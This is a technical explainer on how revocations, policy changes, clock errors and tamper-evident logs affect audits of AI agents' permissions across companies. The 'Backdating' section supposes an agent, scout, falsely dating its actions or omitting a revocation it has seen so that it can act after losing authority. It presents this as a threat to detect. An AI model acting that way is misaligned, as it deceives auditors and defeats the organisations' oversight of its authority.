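Li and Feigenbaum attribute the difficulty of revocation to an implicit negation. Anyone who accepts a certificate must conclude that the issuer has not revoked it, which requires complete information about revocations. The information must also be current, because the list keeps growing. No distributed system can deliver perfectly current information to everyone, so people have to rely on recent information.

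The usual guarantee is that a certificate is good until it expires, unless you hear that the issuer has revoked it. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest thought this guarantee was not very useful, because whoever accepts the certificate always has to check whether it has been revoked. He proposed that a certificate should be definitely good from T1 to T2, and that the issuer should only expect it to stay good until T3. Li and Feigenbaum reply that the original problem remains between T2 and T3.

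They prefer to read a certificate as a statement about what its issuer believed when issuing it:

**At time t0, the issuer believes b to be true from t1 to t2.**

If company A revokes scout's certificate in April, it no longer believes b, but the statement that it believed b on 1 March remains true. That statement is weaker than b itself, since the issuer may have been wrong about b all along.

Checking a revocation list brings the statement up to date. If scout's certificate isn't on the list of 12 March, company A still believed b on that day, which becomes the certificate's "fresh time". Suppose somebody wants to use the certificate at time tu, its fresh time is tf, and they accept information up to dt old. They need to check that:

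**t1 ≤ tu ≤ t2 and tf ≥ tu − dt**

Suppose company B accepts information up to seven days old. Scout presents its certificate on 15 March, when company B has the list of 12 March. The certificate is within its validity period and the list is only three days old, so company B accepts the certificate. On 19 March, company B downloads a new list and discovers that company A revoked the certificate on 14 March.

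The certificate was therefore already invalid when scout used it, but company B still followed its own rule, and no later list can change that. Li and Feigenbaum point out that this matters to insurers, who can set the limit dt and refuse to pay unless the customer proves that they kept to it. A shorter limit reduces the risk of accepting a revoked certificate but requires more communication. Another option is to issue short-lived certificates that nobody can revoke, which removes the need for the check but lets a thief use a stolen key until the certificate expires.

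### Expiry and withdrawal

Expiry doesn't change what was true in March, but it can make that harder to check. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (RFC 5280; Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes a procedure that checks a certificate against the current date. Software may also support checks against a past date, but the standard doesn't require it. An auditor who runs ordinary software on scout's certificate in December will therefore see it fail.

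December's revocation list may not help either, because under the standard that Li and Feigenbaum discuss, a revoked certificate only has to appear on one list after it expires. They recommend that issuers keep a complete list of revoked certificates, including expired ones, with their revocation dates.

They also recommend abolishing the "hold", which temporarily disables a certificate. Without holds, an auditor needs only the date a certificate stopped being valid, rather than every change in its status. Holds also conflict with a rule in Li and Feigenbaum's logic that allows the inference that an issuer who believes something today also believed it earlier. That inference would be wrong if the certificate had been on hold last week. *CRL and CRL entry extensions*, part of the industry's rules for website certificates, now bars holds.

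Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent "shall not affect the lawfulness of processing based on consent before its withdrawal". Suppose Pam consents in March to a hospital reading her scan, and withdraws her consent in May. Her withdrawal doesn't make a reading in April unlawful, but a reading in June needs another legal ground. Under Article 7(1), the hospital must be able to demonstrate that she consented, so it has to keep evidence of her consent even after she withdraws it.

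The article doesn't cover everything that follows from the April reading, because storing data also counts as processing. The hospital therefore needs a legal ground for keeping a copy after May. Some copies are beyond anyone's control. IAPP's *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, from an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of an employee who agrees to appear in a printed brochure. Withdrawing consent stops future use, but the employer can't recall brochures already in circulation. The employer should act on what it controls, document what it can't change and why, and explain this to the employee.

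An AI agent's past actions are hard to separate from its future ones because its work can continue after it stops. Suppose the agent scout puts a request in company B's queue on 13 March, company A revokes scout's authority on 14 March, and company B's system carries out the request on 15 March. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revoking a credential doesn't stop work that another system has already accepted.

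In their protocol, the issuer first retires the authority. Each service then installs a "fence", after which it accepts nothing more under that authority. A service may still accept work between these two events, but it must provide a receipt showing that it did so before the fence. Effects it has already committed "remain historical facts". In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor retiring the authority stopped a late effect by itself, but runs that combined retirement with a fence rejected it.

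*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* is stricter, requiring authorisation to remain tied to the conditions under which an effect occurs, so withdrawing an approval may invalidate a message already in a queue. Scout's request could pass under Zhu and Wang's approach but fail under this one. Before judging the request, an auditor has to know whether company B's policy applies to making, accepting or carrying it out, and then establish when that event happened.

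### When one delegation in a chain ends

When a manager withdraws a delegation, the agents further down the chain may lose their authority too, which is called cascading revocation. How far the revocation should spread depends on whether those agents have authority from anyone else.

Suppose a service manager delegates to a planning agent and a scheduling agent, and both delegate to scout. Scout then delegates to a translation agent run by company C. If the planning agent withdraws its delegation, a simple cascade revokes the authority of scout and everything below it, including the translation agent, even though scout still has authority from the scheduling agent.

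Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat an agent as authorised while at least one unrevoked path connects it to a trusted starting point. If G is the graph of all delegations and reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, then withdrawing delegation e should revoke exactly these agents:

**reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The example has no such agents. If the scheduling agent had never delegated to scout, both scout and the translation agent would lose their authority. A cascade limited to company A's own agents would then miss the translation agent.

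Liu and colleagues tested this on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the simple cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. The simple cascade revoked the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where that agent had authority from another parent. The researchers designed the workflows, so these figures don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice.

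Simultaneous withdrawals can cause another mistake. Scout keeps its authority if only one of the planning and scheduling agents withdraws, but loses it if both do. A system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph and merges the results would therefore revoke no agent's authority. When Liu and colleagues tried this method on random graphs, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches.

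Past verdicts survive in VERA because each revocation has a date. An agent is authorised at time t if it has a path with no revocation dated t or earlier, so a revocation dated 1 April doesn't affect an action on 15 March. This protection depends on accurate dates. VERA's signed checkpoints reveal whether anyone has deleted or replaced an entry in the revocation log, but the checks that Liu and colleagues describe don't compare an entry's date with when it was added. An entry added in May and dated 1 March could therefore turn scout's permission on 15 March into a prohibition. An auditor who has kept a checkpoint from March can tell that the entry was added after that checkpoint.

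It may also matter which delegation scout was using. Suppose scout reads a record on 2 April, the day after the planning agent withdrew its delegation. In VERA, the scheduling agent's delegation is enough if it covers the same permission. Zhu and Wang also require scout to have switched to that delegation explicitly, so that it can't use a delegation still in force to justify work it began under the withdrawn one. Under their rule, an auditor needs a record of the switch.

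Li and Feigenbaum discuss a similar problem with stolen keys. Suppose two issuers have certified the same key, and one revokes its certificate because the key was stolen. Li and Feigenbaum disagree with other researchers who had argued that the second certificate should then fail too. They object that any issuer could then veto a key by certifying it and later reporting it stolen, and that acceptors would need revocation information from every issuer that might have certified the key. They think the issuers should instead warn each other and revoke their own certificates. Until the second issuer revokes its certificate, the thief can continue to use it.

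### What one new prohibition does

The changes so far take away a certificate, a consent or a delegation. In many deployed policy languages, adding a rule can have the same effect. Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon, allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Suppose company B has this rule in March:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"scout",
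    action == Action::"read",
    resource == Record::"customer_123"
);
```

On 1 April, after the customer complains, it adds another:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"read",
    resource == Record::"customer_123"
);
```

The first rule remains in place, but the answer to the same request changes:

| Policies loaded | Matching "permit" rules | Matching "forbid" rules | Decision |
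|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 0 | Allow |
| April | 1 | 1 | Deny |

April's policies contain all of March's, yet the permission no longer follows, so Cedar is non-monotonic in its rules. XACML lets policy authors choose how to combine rules that disagree. In its deny-overrides mode, a single "deny" decides the outcome, so company B would get the same results as in Cedar. In permit-overrides mode, the action would still be permitted in April.

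Deny-overrides lets administrators block access at once without finding every rule that permits it. But it makes auditing harder, because a "forbid" rule might have applied in March alongside the "permit" rule. The auditor therefore needs the complete set of policies from March and the data used in the decision.

With these, the auditor can rerun the request and get "allow" again, however many prohibitions company B has added since.

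Lawmakers can also make a new rule apply to earlier actions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on using AI to search legal texts, distinguishes the date when a rule enters into force from the date when it starts to apply, which may be earlier. In criminal law, however, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights generally prevents states from convicting people of acts that were not offences at the time. No such limit applies automatically to a company's own policies, so two companies that share data should agree whether new prohibitions can cover earlier actions.

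### Corrected facts and stolen keys

Sometimes the rules stay the same but a recorded fact turns out to be wrong. Suppose company B's register showed on 15 March that customer 123 had consented. In May, a clerk discovers that somebody had mixed up the numbers and the consent came from customer 132. Scout had permission according to the register, even though customer 123 had never agreed.

Database designers handle such cases with two dates. "Valid time" is when something is true in the world, and "transaction time" is when somebody records it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* argues that legal databases also need both. For customer 123, they give two answers about the same day:

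| Question about 15 March | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had the customer consented, according to the register on 15 March? | Yes |
| Had the customer consented, according to the register in May? | No |

If the clerk overwrites the entry, the auditor can no longer find out what company B's system relied on. Whether the permission survives the correction also depends on the policy's wording. It survives if the policy requires only that the register records the customer's consent, but if the policy requires the customer's actual consent, there was never a permission, even though everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

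A forged signature doesn't match the key, so anyone who checks it can see that the supposed author never made the statement. A permission based on that statement was therefore mistaken from the start. A signature made with a stolen key is harder to deal with because it passes the check, and people may not discover the theft until weeks later, after others have relied on the signature.

An entry in a revocation list can include an invalidity date. *2.5.29.24* (Onions, 1997), a registry entry for this field, defines it as the date when the issuer knows or suspects that somebody compromised the key, or when the certificate should otherwise count as invalid. It "may be earlier than the revocation date", which is when the issuer processed the revocation.

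Suppose someone steals a key on 10 March and uses it on 15 March to sign a statement that lets scout read a record. The owner discovers the theft on 2 April, and the issuer revokes the certificate that day with an invalidity date of 10 March. The certificate was still valid on 15 March if we go by the revocation date, but not if we go by the invalidity date.

Much software uses only the revocation date. The invalidity date is a "non-critical" field, so programs that don't recognise it may ignore it. The CA/Browser Forum (2021), an industry body that sets rules for certificate issuers, found that consumer software commonly ignored it. The Forum therefore told issuers of code-signing certificates, which identify who published a program, to use the date of first invalidity as the revocation date. An issuer that learns of a more appropriate date may change the entry in later lists. *CRL and CRL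 entry extensions* and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also tell issuers to backdate the revocation of website certificates when somebody compromised the key earlier. Both acknowledge this is an exception to the best practice in RFC 5280.

Backdating helps software reject signatures made by the thief, but it can remove information that auditors need. If the issuer records an invalidity date of 10 March and a revocation date of 2 April, an auditor can see that the key was already unsafe on 15 March and that the issuer hadn't yet announced it. If the issuer instead enters 10 March as the revocation date and leaves out the invalidity date, company B appears to have accepted a certificate that had already been revoked. To defend itself, company B would need a copy of the list it used on 15 March.

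### When a court changes the rules

A court can change the effect of a rule without changing its text. In Planet49 (2019), for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. Suppose a company had written the rule "a customer consents if the box is ticked" a year earlier. After the ruling, its program would still derive the same permissions from the same records, but the rule was a poor translation of the law.

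The Court normally treats its interpretation as what the law meant from the beginning, so the interpretation also applies to earlier events. Occasionally the Court limits this effect. In Defrenne v Sabena (1976), it held that workers could rely directly on the European rule on equal pay, but not for periods before the judgment unless they had already brought a claim. The court decides whether a ruling affects past actions, so an auditor can't work it out from the policy.

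Lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a rule. Abrogation usually works *ex nunc* ("from now on"), so the rule's past effects remain. Annulment works *ex tunc* ("from then on"), so it removes those effects too. In *Changing Legal Systems*, a pair of papers from 2008, Governatori and Rotolo looked for a logic that could express both.

In one example, a rule from 2006 classes anyone with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another rule gives needy people free council housing. In 2007, lawmakers retroactively remove the first rule, lower the limit to €3,000 and introduce medical aid for needy people. If the removal is an annulment, someone with an income of €4,000 can't claim medical aid and also loses the right to housing. If it is an abrogation, lawyers may argue that this person keeps the housing but can't use their old status to claim medical aid. Abrogation can therefore undo some past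 effects and leave others in place.

Governatori and Rotolo show how the difference spreads through a chain of rules. Here is their worked example, adapted to the dishwasher case:

```
r1: company A is approved    if company A passed the inspection.
r2: scout may read           if company A is approved
                                and the customer consents.
r3: scout may book a visit   if scout may read.
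r4: scout may book a visit   if the customer ordered a repair.
```

Company A has passed the inspection, and the customer has consented and ordered a repair. Lawmakers then remove r1:

| Conclusion | Before the change | If r1 is abrogated | If r1 is annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A is approved | Yes | Yes, from before | No |
| Scout may read | Yes | Yes, from before | No |
| Scout may book a visit | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of r4 |

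The booking survives annulment for the same reason that a shared agent survives in VERA: it has independent support.

Removing r1 doesn't achieve annulment if the logic lets earlier conclusions carry over. Rule r2 is still in force, and its conditions held when somebody applied it, so "scout may read" would remain. Governatori and Rotolo therefore add rules that mark the approval as annulled and pass this mark on to conclusions that depended on the approval. To do the same for real actions, an auditor needs to know which permissions relied on which rules, and a log that contains only "allow" and "deny" doesn't include this information.

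Methods that ignore time have the opposite problem. Deleting r1 and recalculating everything removes the approval and the permission to read, which is right for annulment but wrong for abrogation. Governatori and Rotolo concluded in 2008 that such methods were unsuitable for retroactive changes. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), Rotolo softened this conclusion and found that, under some restrictions, they could capture significant aspects of both annulment and abrogation.

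Annulment can also restore an earlier rule. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a monarch who has the power to deactivate rules and uses it to end an obligation to paint fences. When parliament retroactively removes that power, the obligation returns. The same could happen with agreements in JustAct. Suppose scout acts under g1 after the companies have replaced it with g2, and the action is therefore prohibited. If a court then finds that whoever signed g2 for company A had no authority to do so, g1 was arguably in force throughout, which would make scout's action permitted.

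### Then in force, or as we judge it now?

Governatori and Rotolo's logic gives each conclusion two times. One is the time the conclusion is about, and the other is the version of the law from which somebody derives it. They stress that a retroactive change doesn't alter the old version. It creates a new version with a different account of the past. An auditor can therefore ask two questions about scout's reading on 15 March:

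- **Permitted under the rules then in force:** does permission follow from the version of 15 March?
- **Lawful as we now judge it:** does it follow from today's version?

The first answer is settled once the action is over, because the version of 15 March doesn't change. The second answer can change whenever somebody adopts a new version. A logic can calculate the second answer for today but can't guarantee it for next year, because it depends on what lawmakers and courts decide. A theorem about lasting permissions can therefore guarantee only the first answer.

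"The rules then in force" needs a careful definition, because a court that annuls a rule may declare that it was never in force, and one that reinterprets a rule may declare that it always had the new meaning. The phrase must mean the rules as people recorded and interpreted them at the time, applied to the facts then on record. Otherwise, a later ruling could change which rules count as having been in force, and the first question would become the same as the second.

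Companies could try to fix the second answer too, by agreeing never to reopen a verdict. Such an agreement could prevent disputes between them, but it wouldn't bind a customer, regulator or court that hadn't agreed to it.

It would be unfair for company B to judge scout's behaviour by a rule that nobody could have known about in March. But to decide whether it may keep the customer's data or owes compensation, company B usually needs the law as it stands now. An auditor should report the two answers separately and say which version of the rules each one uses.

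In the table below, "past verdict" means the answer to the second question, since none of these changes alters the first:

| Change | Effect on past verdicts | Effect on future actions | What the auditor must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate expires | None | It no longer supports new actions | The certificate and its revocation status at the time |
| An issuer revokes a certificate, or a person withdraws consent | Normally none; GDPR Article 7(3) states this for consent | New actions need another ground | The certificate or consent, and the dates of the action and the withdrawal |
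| Someone withdraws a delegation higher up the chain | None, if the revocation has an honest date | Agents without another valid path lose their authority | The delegation graph and revocation log at the time, and which path the agent used |
| An organisation adds a prohibition | None, unless the new rule applies to earlier actions | In Cedar or deny-overrides, it defeats existing permissions | The complete set of policies at the time, and the data used in the decision |
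| Someone corrects a fact | May overturn them, depending on whether the policy refers to the record or the truth | The system uses the corrected fact | Both versions of the record and the date of the correction |
| A signature turns out to be forged | Overturns permissions that depended on it | Nobody can rely on it | The signed message and the public key |
| Someone discovers that a key was stolen | May overturn permissions based on signatures made after the theft | Nobody should accept the key | Every revocation list as published, with both dates, and proof of when the signature existed |
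| A court reinterprets a rule | Often overturns them, unless the court limits its ruling to the future | The new interpretation applies | The text, the interpretation used at the time and the ruling |
| Lawmakers abrogate a rule | Usually none, though some effects may end | The rule produces no new effects | The old rule, and the date and terms of its removal |
| A court or lawmaker annuls a rule or declares an act void | Overturns verdicts that depended on it and have no independent support | Nobody can rely on it | The rules and facts behind each permission |

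## How can an auditor tell whether the action or the policy change came first?

When company A revokes scout's authority, or the two companies replace an agreement, scout's earlier actions normally stay permitted and its later ones are prohibited. The verdict on an action taken around that time therefore depends on whether the action or the change came first. The companies' records may not settle the order, because each company dates events by its own clock.

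### When two clocks overlap

Suppose company B's system records that scout read a customer's record at 12:00:03, and company A's system records that it revoked scout's authority at 12:00:06. Company B's clock may be wrong by up to 5 seconds in either direction, and company A's by up to 2. Each timestamp then stands for a range of possible times:

| Event | Timestamp | Maximum error | Earliest time | Latest time |
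|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout reads the record | 12:00:03 | 5 seconds | 11:59:58 | 12:00:08 |
| Company A revokes scout's authority | 12:00:06 | 2 seconds | 12:00:04 | 12:00:08 |

Scout may have read the record at 12:00:01, before a revocation at 12:00:05. But it may also have read it at 12:00:07, after the same revocation. *SoK* (2026), a paper on how intrusion detection systems reason about time, gives the general rule. If the clocks' errors are at most e1 and e2, the event stamped t1 certainly came before the one stamped t2 only if:

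**t2 − t1 > e1 + e2**

Here the timestamps differ by 3 seconds and the errors add up to 7 seconds, so the timestamps don't prove either order. The revocation's timestamp would have to be later than 12:00:10 to prove that scout acted first.

More accurate clocks produce fewer ties. Google's Spanner database uses a clock service that returns an earliest and a latest time instead of a single value, and its error averages about 4 milliseconds, according to lecture slides from Princeton University (2025). If the companies never recorded how wrong their clocks could be, the auditor can't calculate the ranges.

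Having one system record both events is safer. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, for example, company B's service installs the "fence" that ends scout's authority there, so it can record the fence and scout's requests in the same sequence. Without such a system, the auditor may have to leave some pairs of events unordered, as *In System Alignments we Trust!* (2025) does when it combines logs from different sources.

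### Order without clocks

An auditor can also order records by the hashes they contain. If one message contains the hash of another, the other must have existed first. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a system for sharing data without a central server. Each delegation, revocation or update contains hashes of the latest events on its author's device at the time. If these links lead back from event y to event x, then x came first. If no chain of links connects them in either direction, the events are "concurrent", meaning only that the links don't show their order.

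In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice lets Bob edit her inspection notes, and Bob lets Eve, who works at the customer's plant, edit the entry for one valve. Alice learns that somebody has stolen Eve's tablet, and revokes Eve's access. The system treats three updates from Eve's account as follows:

- The revocation cites the first update, so that update came earlier and remains valid.
- The second update and the revocation don't cite each other. They are concurrent, and the system rejects the update.
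- The third update cites the revocation but still relies on the access that Alice revoked. The system rejects it, and no properly working device would have created it.

The second update may be the thief's, or Eve may have made it before the theft. The system rejects it in both cases.

A person whose read access has been revoked can still receive data written before the revocation or concurrently with it. Another device may already have sent them the data before receiving the revocation, and nobody can take it back. Kuessner and colleagues prove that once someone may read a particular update, no later event removes that permission. Permission to write is less durable, because devices can cancel an update they have already applied when they receive a concurrent revocation.

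### Who bears the risk of a tie?

An auditor who can't establish the order still needs a verdict. The companies could adopt any of these rules:

| Rule for ties | Who bears the risk | Weakness | Verdict on scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit the action unless the revocation provably came first | The customer and company B | An actor benefits from an inaccurate clock, which produces more ties | Permitted |
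| Prohibit the action unless it provably came first | The actor | Whoever revokes authority benefits from an inaccurate clock | Prohibited |
| Compare the timestamps and ignore the errors | Whichever side the clock errors happen to hurt | Either company can gain by setting its clock wrong | Permitted |
| Choose the more probable order | Both sides | Someone has to estimate how likely each error is | Permitted, if all errors are equally likely |

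For the last rule, suppose the two clocks' errors are independent and every error within the limits is equally likely. The probability that scout acted first is then 80%. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) uses such probabilities to order events, but finds that the resulting order can be circular. Suppose event X happened 2, 4 or 9 seconds after noon, Y happened 1, 6 or 8 seconds after noon, and Z happened 3, 5 or 7 seconds after noon, with each combination of times equally likely. X then probably came before Z, Z before Y, and Y before X, each with a probability of 5/9. An auditor who has to order an action, a revocation and a renewed grant could face the same problem.

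The rule can also depend on what the action did. Kuessner and colleagues reject concurrent writes but allow concurrent reads, so writers may lose honest work and owners can't stop some late reading. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets* (2023) instead accepts an update if the events the update's author had seen authorised it, even if someone was revoking that authority at the same time. The update may still have no effect once the system has ordered the events.

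This suggests treating scout's conduct and the result of its action separately. If scout booked a repair visit before it could have known of the revocation, company B could cancel the booking without blaming scout. Cancelling doesn't help with a disclosure, which nobody can undo. The companies should choose their rule before any dispute arises, because afterwards each will know which rule favours it.

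### What can spread without coordination

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the questions whose answers don't depend on the order in which information arrives. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states roughly that a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that extra input never removes a result.

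"Consistently" means that the program produces the same results whatever order its messages arrive in. "Coordination" means messages that the machines would have to exchange even if one of them already held all the data, such as messages confirming that nothing more is coming.

Deadlock detection and garbage collection illustrate the idea. In a deadlock, two database operations each wait for the other to finish. A machine that finds one can report it at once, because no further information will show that the deadlock isn't there. Garbage collection deletes objects that no running program can still reach. A machine that finds no path to an object can't safely delete it until all the other machines have reported, because one of them may have a record of a path.

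One direction of the theorem is fairly easy to see. A monotonic program only adds to its conclusions, so a late message can't make an earlier conclusion wrong. The other direction is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every way of avoiding coordination. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) points out that the original proof covered only Datalog queries on a particular model of a network, although people cited the theorem much more widely. The paper extends the theorem to any function whose inputs and outputs have an order, and to tasks with several acceptable results.

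In JustAct, the answer to "has the customer stated s1?" can change from no to yes but never back, so statements can spread slowly. Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest keeping them in a set that only grows, which lets two agents combine their copies by taking every statement that appears in either. An auditor who has the customer's signed consent doesn't need to check for a newer copy.

Agents have to synchronise whenever they change the agreements, because an agreement such as g1 can stop being one. Esterhuyse and colleagues imagine a shared ledger for these changes, but it would put only the agreements in order. If scout acts while news of g2 is still spreading, the auditor also needs evidence of where the action belongs in that order.

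Hellerstein's 2026 paper describes what coordination has to achieve in such cases. Suppose three people are voting between two candidates, and each candidate has one vote so far. An official can safely announce that nobody has a majority *yet*. To announce that nobody has won, the official must first close the polls, so that the third vote can no longer count. Hellerstein calls an irrevocable decision of this kind a "commitment". Similarly, an auditor can't be sure that nobody revoked scout's authority before noon until someone closes the record for that period. In the hospital example, the registry's signed statements about Pam's consent close the record of withdrawals.

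### Approvals tied to a time

The dated, irrevocable approvals that Esterhuyse and colleagues outline in a footnote avoid much of this coordination. Once the authority has approved g1 for 15 March, the approval never changes, so even an old copy is enough.

The authority can't end an approval early. If it approves g1 for a day at a time and discovers a mistake an hour into the day, agents can still use g1 for the next 23 hours.

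Clock errors also matter when one approval ends and another begins. Suppose the authority approves g1 until midnight and g2 from midnight onwards, and agents' clocks may be wrong by up to 5 seconds. An action stamped 23:59:58 could have happened before or after midnight. From 23:59:55 to 00:00:05, the authority could approve both agreements, which gives actors the benefit of the doubt, or neither, which protects the owners of the data but stops all work for those ten seconds.

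Even with perfect clocks, if scout writes its own timestamp, it can choose a date on which g1 was still approved.

### Backdating

Suppose company A revokes scout's authority on 1 April. Scout reads a record on 2 April but dates the action 31 March. Scout's signature covers the false date and is valid, so checking the signature won't reveal that the date is wrong.

Links between messages only partly establish which came first. Scout can't cite a message that doesn't exist yet, but it can leave out messages it has seen. If it leaves out the revocation, an action it took after the revocation appears concurrent with it. This is why Kuessner and colleagues reject concurrent writes.

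According to *ERA* (Dougal, 2026), if the rules require each agent to link every new event to its own previous one, others can detect when an agent backdates an event by leaving out its own recent events. But if the agent leaves out only other agents' events, they can't tell it from an honest agent with a poor connection.

When two administrators of a chat group remove each other, they may have acted at the same time, or one may have seen the other's message and retaliated with a message that didn't cite it. The links between messages are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on those links can tell the cases apart.

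Backdating can also be accidental, so detecting it doesn't by itself prove dishonesty. Dougal, who works on the Matrix messaging network, points out that someone who restores a phone from a backup may lose the latest events and continue from an older point.

Dougal's solution is a "finality arbiter", a party that everyone trusts to put events in order. It regularly publishes a signed list of the latest events it has received. Those events, and everything they link back to, belong to the period that the list closes. Any event that reaches the arbiter afterwards comes later in the official order, whatever it cites. If the arbiter closes March at midnight on 31 March, scout can't insert an action into March on 2 April.

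This protection can also disadvantage honest agents. If scout really did act on 31 March but was offline until 2 April, its action still counts as late. The arbiter could misbehave too. If it signs two conflicting versions of the order, anyone who has both can prove it, but deliberately delaying an event leaves no such proof.

### Evidence of "not later" and "not earlier"

To prove that scout acted before the revocation, an auditor needs a latest possible time for the action and an earliest possible time for the revocation, and the two bounds require different kinds of evidence.

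A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. Scout sends the hash of its action to an independent service, which adds the current time, accurate to within its clock error, and signs both. The timestamp doesn't prove when scout read the data, because scout could have recorded the action first and read the data later.

A timestamp on the revocation also shows only that company A had written it by then, and company A may have written it an hour earlier. To show that the revocation isn't older, company A would have to include in it something nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the newest entry in a busy public log. The companies can avoid this difficulty by agreeing that a revocation takes effect only when it enters a log they share, regardless of when company A wrote it.

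If scout's actions must enter the same log before they take effect, their positions in it settle the order. The operator must then be unable to rearrange the entries. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, a protocol that lets AI agents attach evidence to their messages, describes a method that comes from public logs of website certificates. The operator hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until one "root" hash remains. For four records with hashes h1 to h4, where H is the hash function:

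**root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )**

The operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of records. To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and H(h1, h2). The auditor hashes the record, combines that hash with these two values and checks that the result matches the root. Even for a log of a million records, this "inclusion proof" contains only 20 hashes.

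A "consistency proof" shows that a newer checkpoint covers all the records of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If company A has kept the checkpoint from 31 March, it can detect if the operator later inserts an action among March's records.

The operator could still maintain two logs and show a different one to each company. To prevent this, the companies can require signatures from witnesses in other organisations. A witness signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has seen before. If both companies insist on the same honest witness, the operator can't get both versions signed. The witness doesn't check whether the records are true, or whether the operator left any out.

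Tokens can show that a permission check didn't use an outdated policy. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive and YouTube. The system keeps copies of its access lists in data centres around the world, and some may be slightly out of date. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's next request against an old copy of the list, Bob will see text that Alice meant to keep from him.

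Zanzibar prevents this with tokens called "zookies":

1. When Charlie saves the text, Zanzibar checks his permission against the latest access list.
2. It returns a zookie containing a time later than all previous changes to the list.
3. Drive stores the zookie with the new text.
4. When Bob tries to open the document, Drive sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must use a copy of the list at least as recent as the zookie.

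The copy therefore reflects Bob's removal. Pang and colleagues chose this method because always using the latest list would require slow communication between distant data centres. A zookie guarantees only that the list is no older than the text, so if Alice removes Bob *after* Charlie saves, the existing zookie still allows a check against a copy that lists Bob.

The method also depends on a single database that gives all changes reliable timestamps. Companies A and B have no such database, but company B could attach the number of its current policy version to each customer record. Scout's action would then have to cite that version or a newer one. This would prove that scout didn't rely on an older policy, but not that it used the latest.

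### Why missing records are the hardest problem

A log can support three different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This record existed by time t | A trusted timestamp, or an inclusion proof for a checkpoint that witnesses signed by t | Whether the record is true, and when the action happened |
| Nobody has altered it since | The record's hash, together with that timestamp or inclusion proof | Whether the record was accurate to begin with |
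| No relevant record is missing | Only partial evidence, unless the rules limit which records count | Whatever nobody submitted |

The first two claims concern a record that the auditor has, but the third concerns every record that might exist, so it has the same difficulty as garbage collection. A consistency proof shows that nobody deleted an entry between two checkpoints, but it can't reveal an action that scout never submitted. *SoK* notes that a system may also lose a record by accident after the event but before storing it.

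Ghosh states that PCM can't prove that a record is absent or that a situation is still current. In tests with 712 false messages, PCM accepted ten. All ten cited real but outdated events. In each case, a program had passed its tests, somebody had then changed the code, and the new version had failed. The sender gave authentic evidence of the pass but left out the failure.

Numbering each agent's records helps an auditor spot missing ones. If the auditor has scout's records 1 to 56 and number 58, number 57 is missing. But if the records stop at 56, the auditor can't tell whether there was ever a 57. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shop in which the customer's checkout message lists all earlier changes to the basket, so that each server can process them before it handles the checkout. An agent could end each job with a similar list of its actions, but it could leave an action off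 the list. If that action was reading Company B's data, Company B's own record of who read its data would reveal the omission, unless that record was incomplete too.

The companies can make the third claim provable by agreeing that a revocation counts only if it appears in the shared log before the action. If scout's action is entry 4,001, the auditor only has to read the 4,000 entries before it to confirm that no effective revocation came first. This rule moves the risk to anyone whose message doesn't reach the log in time. A customer might withdraw consent by phone at noon, and the clerk might not enter it until three. If scout reads the customer's record at one, its action passes the audit, but the customer never agreed to the companies' rule and can still complain.

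## What must an AI agent record so that another organisation can check its permissions?

A shared log can show whether scout acted before or after the rules changed. An auditor at another company also needs to know exactly what scout did, who authorised it and which rules applied. Much of this information comes from the systems that give agents their authority.

### How agents get authority from another company

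OAuth is a family of standards that lets software act for people without knowing their passwords. Suppose company A, a repair firm, orders spare parts online from company B. A's service manager signs in to B's authorisation server and approves access for A's software. The server issues an access token, which the software presents with every request. The token expires after a set time and usually lists broad permissions, called scopes, such as "place orders".

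The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools such as company B's ordering system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. MCP's *Authorization* specification (2026) makes authorisation optional, as the 2025 version did, and covers only connections over the web. Its rules build on OAuth 2.1, an update to OAuth that was still a draft in August 2026.

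A server that follows these rules must check that each token it receives was meant for it. MCP's security rules also forbid "token passthrough", in which a server forwards the token to another service. Suppose company B's ordering system has to reserve a part in a warehouse run by company C. It can't forward scout's token, so it needs one of its own. This prevents company C from accepting a token meant for company B, but company C's log may then contain only company B's name, not scout's or the service manager's. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment can involve many such relationships across several organisations.

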